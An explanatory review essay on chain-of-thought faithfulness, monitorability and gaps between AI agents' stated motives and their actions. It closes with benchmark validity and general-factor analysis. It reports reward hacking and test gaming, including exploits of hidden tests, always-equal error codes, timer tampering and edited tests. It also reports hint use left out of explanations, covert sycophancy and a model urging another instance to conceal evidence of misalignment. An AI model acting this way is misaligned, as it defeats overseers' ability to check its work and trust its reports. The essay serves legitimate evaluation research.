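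The Redwood post has the most recent results. Anthropic had said in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, that such tests no longer work because its models rarely follow hints. Redwood tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints most often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely acknowledged them. However, the newest closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out the acknowledgment. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the post's author is 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

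Every model was less faithful when the hint was right, which is the result most relevant to the gap among correct answers. The median difference was 34 points, but it shrank to 19 after the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. A model may also check a correct hint by solving the problem properly, and then its reasoning does support the answer. But some right answers apparently came from a hint that the model didn't credit in its reasoning.

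Models mention the hint less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, so someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss it. Young searched both for words such as "professor" and "grader", and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A milder explanation is that models usually use the final answer to argue for the option they chose, not to describe how they chose it.

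### Leaving out a hint and giving a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. A written explanation compresses a computation spread across a whole network, so it always omits something.

They sampled 128 responses per question, kept those that followed the hint, and calculated Pass@K as the chance that at least one of K responses mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the small model Gemma-3-4B got close to 90% at $K = 16$, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. All three showed little improvement with other kinds of hint. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in sixteen. Since a user normally gets one response, Pass@K measures whether the model can mention the hint rather than whether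 it usually does.

Their other experiment asked whether the reasoning affects the answer at all or merely decorates it. They took the reasoning $c_h$ that a model wrote with the hint and attached it to the question $x$ without the hint. If $c$ is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect is

$$\text{NIE} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

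where NIE stands for "natural indirect effect". With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. So the reasoning was doing some of the work.

That rules out the idea that such reasoning is always written for show, but it doesn't make the stated reason the whole story. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for B, and the argument then makes B more likely. Without the professor, the model might have written an argument for C. Someone who reads the argument learns how the answer was defended but not why the model was defending that answer. (The small model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint was also poor at it, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but the results from two other faithfulness tests held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only responses that contained none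 of the hint's words.)

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers a different defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which argues that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. If the model has to work out what the hint means, it will probably need to do so in its written reasoning.

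METR therefore used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model couldn't guess, and clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a software update note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. A separate model, which was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't.

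These results are strong evidence that written reasoning reveals complicated thinking, at least in the three models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. However, METR had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably. Its main definition of faithfulness is also generous. In one invented example, a model works through a clue's arithmetic, 7 + 8 × 2, but claims to have seen the instructions in a dream. The definition counts this as faithful because all the steps are there. A monitor would learn that something odd had happened, but the model would have given a false source for its answer.

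### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Hint experiments test one influence, chosen by the researcher. A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the question changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models make such predictions. Each predictor saw a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly different question, and guessed the answer to the second one. It guessed again after reading the tested model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

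$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain". If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The questions came mainly from tables of real cases, such as patients who might have heart disease, with up to two details changed. The explanations contained useful information, but most of the possible improvement was still missing.

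Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The principle sounds reasonable and fits the first choice, but GPT-5.2 evidently didn't use it to decide between the two groups. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either reversal, though it is less likely to explain both.

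A model could do well on this test and still fail a hint experiment. It might accurately explain how age and chest pain affect its diagnoses, yet not mention when a doctor's suggestion overrides those factors. Success with hints doesn't guarantee general honesty either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

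Karvonen and colleagues looked for influences that nobody had planted. For instance, their automated investigator found that the input names "max" and "min" misled Gemma-3-27B about the output of a short function. The model misdescribed the output in 26 of 30 responses. It made the mistake in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which did not change what the function did.

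They then trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their own answers. Both improved considerably, including on planted hints, but they didn't clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. In another experiment, two small models learned to predict each other's behavior as accurately as their own. So there was no sign that a model could learn something about itself through introspection that an outsider couldn't.

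Mayne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because the tested model's own explanations helped predictors more than those from other models, even stronger ones. The two results may be compatible. A model that generally treats age as the most important factor in heart disease will tend both to diagnose by age and to mention age when it explains a diagnosis. Its explanation would then help predictors more than another model's, even if the explanation came from that general tendency and not from any access to how the model reached this particular answer.

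### Monitorability

OpenAI has largely set faithfulness aside in favour of *monitorability*, which its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. The paper gives the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. Its written reasoning isn't completely faithful to its computation, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

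OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some make a controlled change, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behavior. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs caused no significant decline in monitorability. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether models adapt their moral judgments to please a user.

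Chance switches also distorted these measurements. When a change to the prompt has no real effect, about half of the estimates still come out above zero, and OpenAI originally counted all of those as effects. One evaluation seemed to show monitorability falling late in training. Guan and colleagues then used some of the runs to select the questions and the rest to measure them, and found that the apparent fall was mostly noise.

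In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the December results may not hold for newer models.

Monitorability is useful for catching misbehavior, but it is a weaker standard than justified reasoning. A monitor can succeed by noticing that an answer appears without reasoning that leads to it, even if the model never gives the real reason.

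### People who give the wrong reasons

People also give reasons that didn't influence their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the stockings' position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with common-sense theories about what influences people, which outsiders could apply just as well. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest something similar about small language models.

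In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an effect they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features found only in the face they had rejected. This shows that someone can give a false explanation fluently and sincerely, though not that people's ordinary explanations are false. Similarly, a model's false explanation is weak evidence that it is trying to deceive anyone.

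No person could report every influence on their answers, so it would be unfair to require that of a model. But it seems reasonable to expect a model to mention an explicit hint that decided its answer. The shoppers probably didn't know that position affected them, whereas in most hint experiments the model can quote the hint, such as the professor's opinion, from the prompt. We would likewise expect a student who copied an answer from a stolen key to know where it came from.

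For subtler influences, institutions don't rely much on people's explanations either. Examiners mark papers without seeing the names, and a judge with a financial stake in a case has to step aside, however good her reasons for a ruling might sound. Testers can also remove the suspected influence and run the model again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a judge.

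## Agents' stated motives and what they do

Researchers use hint experiments to study why a model gave an answer. With agents, they can also study whether what the agent does fits the aim it states or the one its user gave it. In June 2026, this question complicated an ordinary capability measurement, which produced three very different numbers for the same model.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

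METR measures agents by their *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then fits a curve to the results, roughly

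$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve $\sigma$ is the same as in item response theory, so the agent has a 50% chance of success when $t$ equals $h$.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it retrieved hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

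| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The last one lies far beyond the longest tasks, so it depends on extending the curve to a range where a moderate change in success rates has a huge effect on the estimated horizon. If $\beta$ were 0.6, for example, the three horizons would correspond to success rates of 57%, 87% and 95% on eight-hour tasks.

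Finding an exploit takes real means-ends ability, but an agent that was asked to write a program can't give the person who asked a good reason for copying the answer. METR's usual method builds this need for justification into the score by treating the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated. This can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs instead also affects the measurement, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

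METR fell back on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR's result depends on how much of the cheating it caught. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written task.

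Suppose a function should return 4 when its input is 2. In the "one-off" version of the task, the test requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The agents were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero. Any pass means the agent's code satisfies the tests by violating the written task.

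GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Some agents edited the tests, while others used more inventive methods. GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string, and noted in a comment that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often a function had run and returned a different answer the second time.

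Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on some tasks than on others. On conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human helped more on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1 improved much less. This option let agents reject part of the goal, which most benchmarks treat as fixed.

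Passing a test shows what the code does but not why the agent wrote it. One task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated option names, but the test had been altered to require that an outdated name take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority, explaining that it should "maintain backward compatibility". That is often a good reason in software engineering, but here it contradicted the task. Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

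### Preferences that training put there

Testers can judge a stated motive more easily if they know the real one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made the real motives known by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute $i$ got a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and +100, and the character always chose the option $o$ with the larger total

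$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute. The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. Since the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them, and common sense was no help.

New choices showed that the models had learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained these choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These are the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used:

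| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used, and 0.75 means about 56%. The highest correlation found for people is about 0.80. Practice also improved the models' reports about preferences nobody had trained into them, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

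This is good evidence that a model can report something true about what drives its choices, even when it can't guess the answer from general knowledge. It is weaker evidence of introspection. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected, because training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have made it likely to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly without inspecting its own workings. The models were also speaking for a character, and a model could describe a character's tastes accurately but still be wrong about its own motives. Finally, the models had no reason to misreport a taste in condos, whereas an agent rewarded for cheating during training may have learned to hide it.

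### Declared values and choices

Researchers usually don't know a model's preferences in advance, so they compare its *stated preferences* (what it says it prefers) with its *revealed preferences* (what its choices imply it prefers). Both terms come from economics.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis. A model saw a patient's details and reported the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. In a separate prompt it chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of missing an illness and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, a model that wants to keep the expected cost low should diagnose the illness when

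$$p\, c_{FN} > (1-p)\, c_{FP}$$

Suppose a model, when asked, rates missing an illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose the illness whenever the probability of illness, $p$, is above 10%. If it diagnoses the illness only when $p$ is above 40%, its choices imply that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems, using a version of this rule that allows for some randomness. The models' choices were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but all of the models had trouble describing those costs and adopting costs that a user specified. The preferences revealed by their choices described the models' actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

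One weakness of the method is that it relies on the model's own report of $p$. If the model acts as though the risk were 10% but reports 40%, an honest statement about costs will look false. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of eliciting the probability, and the results didn't change significantly.

Broader values are harder to compare, partly because a model may not have a definite ranking of them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values from a set of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured agreement between the stated and observed rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

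When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, so much of its apparent inconsistency came from forcing it to rank values it didn't clearly rank. Models gave such neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. But when they could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below because too few firm choices remained. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent.

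*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with their decisions in concrete but imaginary scenarios. In one comparison, it asked a model whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then told the model that it controlled a trolley heading for five people. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the second answer is no more an actual choice than the first.

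Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out, or at least start, whichever task they chose. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on Elo, the chess rating scale, which means that a model would choose such a question over a comfortable one only about 14% of the time, all else being equal.

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and argue that a helpful and honest model wouldn't do it. They didn't ask the models for their motives, so the conflict is with the aims developers train for rather than with the models' stated motives. They also relied on the models to judge which questions were uncomfortable. Still, this sort of test can find a tendency that wouldn't show up in the models' answers, because the models never answer the questions they avoid.

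The order of the options also influenced the choices. Six of the 20 models were so biased towards the first or second position that they would pick it at least 76% of the time when two questions were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues corrected the preference scores for this bias.

### Asking the agent afterwards

A third approach is to let an agent act and then ask whether it did what the user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, its code found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. The code also interfered with the timer, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

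METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where o3 had cheated, it reliably answered that its actions were in line with the user's intentions.

The ten "no" answers are consistent with a model that can tell the action was unjustified but doesn't use that judgment when it acts. This pattern is almost the reverse of the hint experiments, in which models defended their answers without mentioning the hints that had influenced them. A doubtful-sounding question might also prompt a "no", so interpreting these answers requires knowing how often o3 would say "no" about an honest solution. Its "yes" answers on other tasks at least show that it doesn't always answer "no".

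Telling o3 in advance not to cheat made little difference. On another task, METR separately tried telling it not to cheat, not to "reward hack" (get a high score by unintended means), and to solve the task in the intended way. With each instruction, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20. METR notes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. People who tried METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

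These examples came from tasks that METR examined closely because cheating was common there. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs across all of HCAST, one of its larger sets of tasks.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to admit misbehavior. After its normal answer, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking often confessed to misbehavior it had concealed in its answer, and that the training modestly improved its honesty. This could make an agent's reports more accurate without making it cheat less, since cheating that scores well is still rewarded. The agent may also confess to breaking an instruction without explaining what it was trying to achieve.

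### Reasoning and later justification

Users usually see an agent's justification for a decision but not the reasoning it wrote beforehand. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested which of the two stands up better to questioning. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas chosen because they have no clear right answer.

For each verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument in the reasoning and, separately, in the justification. Each type has standard critical questions. For an argument from consequences, for example, one question is how likely the consequences are. The model had to answer these questions. Two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated each answer and then the defence as a whole on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion.

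The reasoning did better than the justification on every measure except the relevance of individual answers, where both were nearly perfect. These are average differences on a scale from 0 to 1, for the eight models whose reasoning or a summary of it was available:

| | Individual answers | Whole defence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | +0.035 | +0.037 |
| Relevance | +0.002 | +0.017 |
| Sufficiency | +0.027 | +0.023 |

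The differences are small. Each rating had three levels, half a point apart, so a difference of 0.037 would result if the reasoning scored one level higher in about 7% of cases and the same in the rest. The comparison also favored the reasoning, because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning but only the justification when defending its justification. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. The reasoning was usually longer too, but its advantage wasn't largest for the models with the longest reasoning.

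In 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models reasoned from consequences. But a single judge did all the classifying, and some of these differences are probably due to inconsistent labelling.

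A low score in this study doesn't always mean that a model reasons badly. Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 55% of cases, mostly because it qualified its position when challenged. That may be the right response to a dilemma with no clear answer. Outright self-contradiction occurred in only about 2% of all cases. The study also compares two things a model writes, and the verdict may not have come from either.

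### Inferring a motive from a trace

Agents' traces often contain more evidence than their answers. To find cheating in some of o3's runs, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and estimate how likely it was that any cheating was intentional. People then checked the runs it flagged, because many were false alarms.

Some runs were easy to interpret. In the graphics task, o3 wrote a description of its program stating that if it could see the precomputed answer, it would return it, which is strong evidence of a plan. In a task involving programming contest problems, agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly believed were in the files. METR counted this as reward hacking because it thought the models had probably picked up the behavior in training, but it wasn't sure that trying to read nonexistent answers was cheating.

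An agent's stated plan doesn't establish its motive. METR suggests that models may treat some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking. An agent that sees a task this way could write the same trace as one that would ignore any user's wishes to get a higher score. To distinguish them, a tester would have to change the situation, for example by making it obvious that somebody will rely on the program.

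Traces that contain no sign of bad intentions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behavior, but said it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

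### Whether a model has motives at all

Most of these studies avoid claiming that models want anything. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly compares models' "behavioural dispositions" with what the same models say when asked. Comparing text with behavior is enough for a user who wants to know whether an agent's stated aims predict what it will do.

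The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behavior. By this standard, the claim that GPT-5 wants to pass tests has a mixed record. It predicts the 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fairly well, but not the drop to 9% when GPT-5 could hand the task to a human. An aim of finishing the task somehow would fit both figures better. Critics reply that good predictions aren't enough, because supposing that a thermostat wants the house to be warm also predicts its behavior.

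The experiments on rats suggest the more limited question of whether an agent cheats to achieve something or out of habit. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. It thinks they learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn a reward, and kept doing it in the evaluations. In Adams's experiment, rats with a lot of training likewise kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted.

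The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench tell the agent not to contort its code to pass flawed tests, which comes close to devaluing the outcome. Under these instructions, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, as an agent pursuing its user's goal should. It still cheated more than half the time on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which looks more like habit, although flawed tests may also be harder to recognise in a large software project. A cleaner experiment would be to tell the agent partway through a task that nobody will run the tests. If it still rigged its code to pass them, habit would be a better explanation than any aim it stated.

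## Whether the two scores separate across models

The studies so far mostly compare success with justification within one model's outputs. Anyone building a test suite with separate scores for means-ends learning and justified reasoning also has to compare models with each other. If the models that do best on one score always do best on the other, the suite may be measuring a single ability twice.

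### Two abilities in two formats

Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly with each other, which psychologists call *convergent validity*, and less strongly with tests of other abilities, which they call *discriminant validity*. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If scores on one predict scores on the other no better than they predict scores on a trivia quiz, there is little reason to say that either benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

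A score also depends on the format of the test. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) cites a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably formed a general opinion of each child and rated both traits accordingly. A language-model judge that gives long answers higher scores could make two scores correlate in the same way.

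Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For example, a tester could measure general learning and justified reasoning in both games and office paperwork. In the paperwork, a model might show general learning by working out from rejected forms what an office accepts, and justified reasoning by using written rules to justify its decisions.

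| | Learning, games | Justification, games | Learning, paperwork | Justification, paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning, games** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Justification, games** | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| **Learning, paperwork** | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| **Justification, paperwork** | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a test agrees with a repeat of itself. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.60 are between tests of the same ability in different formats, so each ability carries over from games to paperwork. Both are higher than 0.30 and 0.35, where neither the ability nor the format matches, and higher than 0.50 and 0.45, where only the format does. Two separate abilities should produce this pattern. (Campbell and Fiske also check that the abilities relate to each other in the same way in every format, but this needs at least three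 abilities.)

Real tests have failed this comparison. In a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and with parts of an ordinary intelligence test that used different formats at 0.29 to 0.40. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

None of the studies described so far fills in all four rows for language models. RGDT-Bench, the benchmark of rule-governed decisions, produces two scores, but both come from the same responses to the same cases. Its accuracy score also doesn't measure means-ends learning, because the models couldn't learn from the results of their decisions. The existing evidence therefore only supports comparisons between justification and success in general.

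### When one ability looks like two

Two scores can also look distinct just because the tests are noisy. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate if both tests were perfectly reliable:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose success and justification correlate at 0.60, and their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.60. The corrected correlation is $0.60/\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.93. The scores appear to share 36% of their variance before correction and 86% after it, which would leave little variance for a second ability to explain. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be only 0.63, and the two tests would be measuring partly different abilities.

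The correction assumes that errors in the two tests are independent. A model that misreads a date may get both the decision and its justification wrong, which raises the correlation between two marks from the same run. It's therefore better to correlate the scores across models using marks from separate runs. Measuring the gap among correct answers still requires both marks from the same run, and a tester can do both by running each item several times.

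The formula uses the reliability of a model's overall score, not of a single label. When human reviewers checked the RGDT-Bench labels, Zhao and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.687 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's score averages more than 14,000 responses, so random errors in the labels should largely cancel out. Evidence-grounded accuracy in the single-cell study is based on 18 questions, so it is much less reliable.

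The correlation estimate is also more precise with more models. An observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about −0.41 to 0.95 with six models and from about 0.39 to 0.75 with 50.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Most benchmark scores correlate strongly with each other. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many underlying abilities would explain this. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

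$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a model's list of benchmark scores, $f$ is its level on a few hidden factors, $L$ is how strongly each factor affects each benchmark, and $e$ is error. A factor that affects nearly every benchmark is a *general factor*, like the one Spearman proposed for human intelligence.

Kearns describes two early studies. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found that a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had expected separate abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get a statistical model with those divisions to fit.

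More recent studies also find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models, but from only five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between one of those five, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among them. The size of a general factor therefore depends partly on which benchmarks researchers include.

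On its *benchmark correlations* page, the research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One sentence on the page reverses the two figures.) Sharing a category evidently raises the correlation only slightly, which is weak evidence of discriminant validity.

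Scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because newer models are better at most things. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) checked how much of the general factor this trend explained, using a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot in which 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no drop.

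Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks of paid work measured something distinct. They didn't form their own factor under the rule he had fixed in advance. But when he predicted each of them from the other eleven benchmarks, several factors explained 80.8% of the variance, compared with 77.1% for a single average. This advantage was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. A group of tests can therefore contain some extra information without forming its own factor.

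A justification score would need both of Zhu's tests. If the other benchmarks failed to predict it, it might be measuring something new or might just be noisy. Zhu recommends an outside criterion for a benchmark that measures something the others don't. For rule-governed decisions, this could be how often a model's decisions are upheld on appeal.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a narrower check of a proposed creativity factor. The factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in scores across six creative domains, and 76.8% after the researchers removed the part of the scores that fluid reasoning predicted. So the creativity scores share something that the measure of fluid reasoning doesn't capture. A similar check for justification would remove the part of the justification scores that accuracy predicts, then test whether the remaining scores agree across formats.

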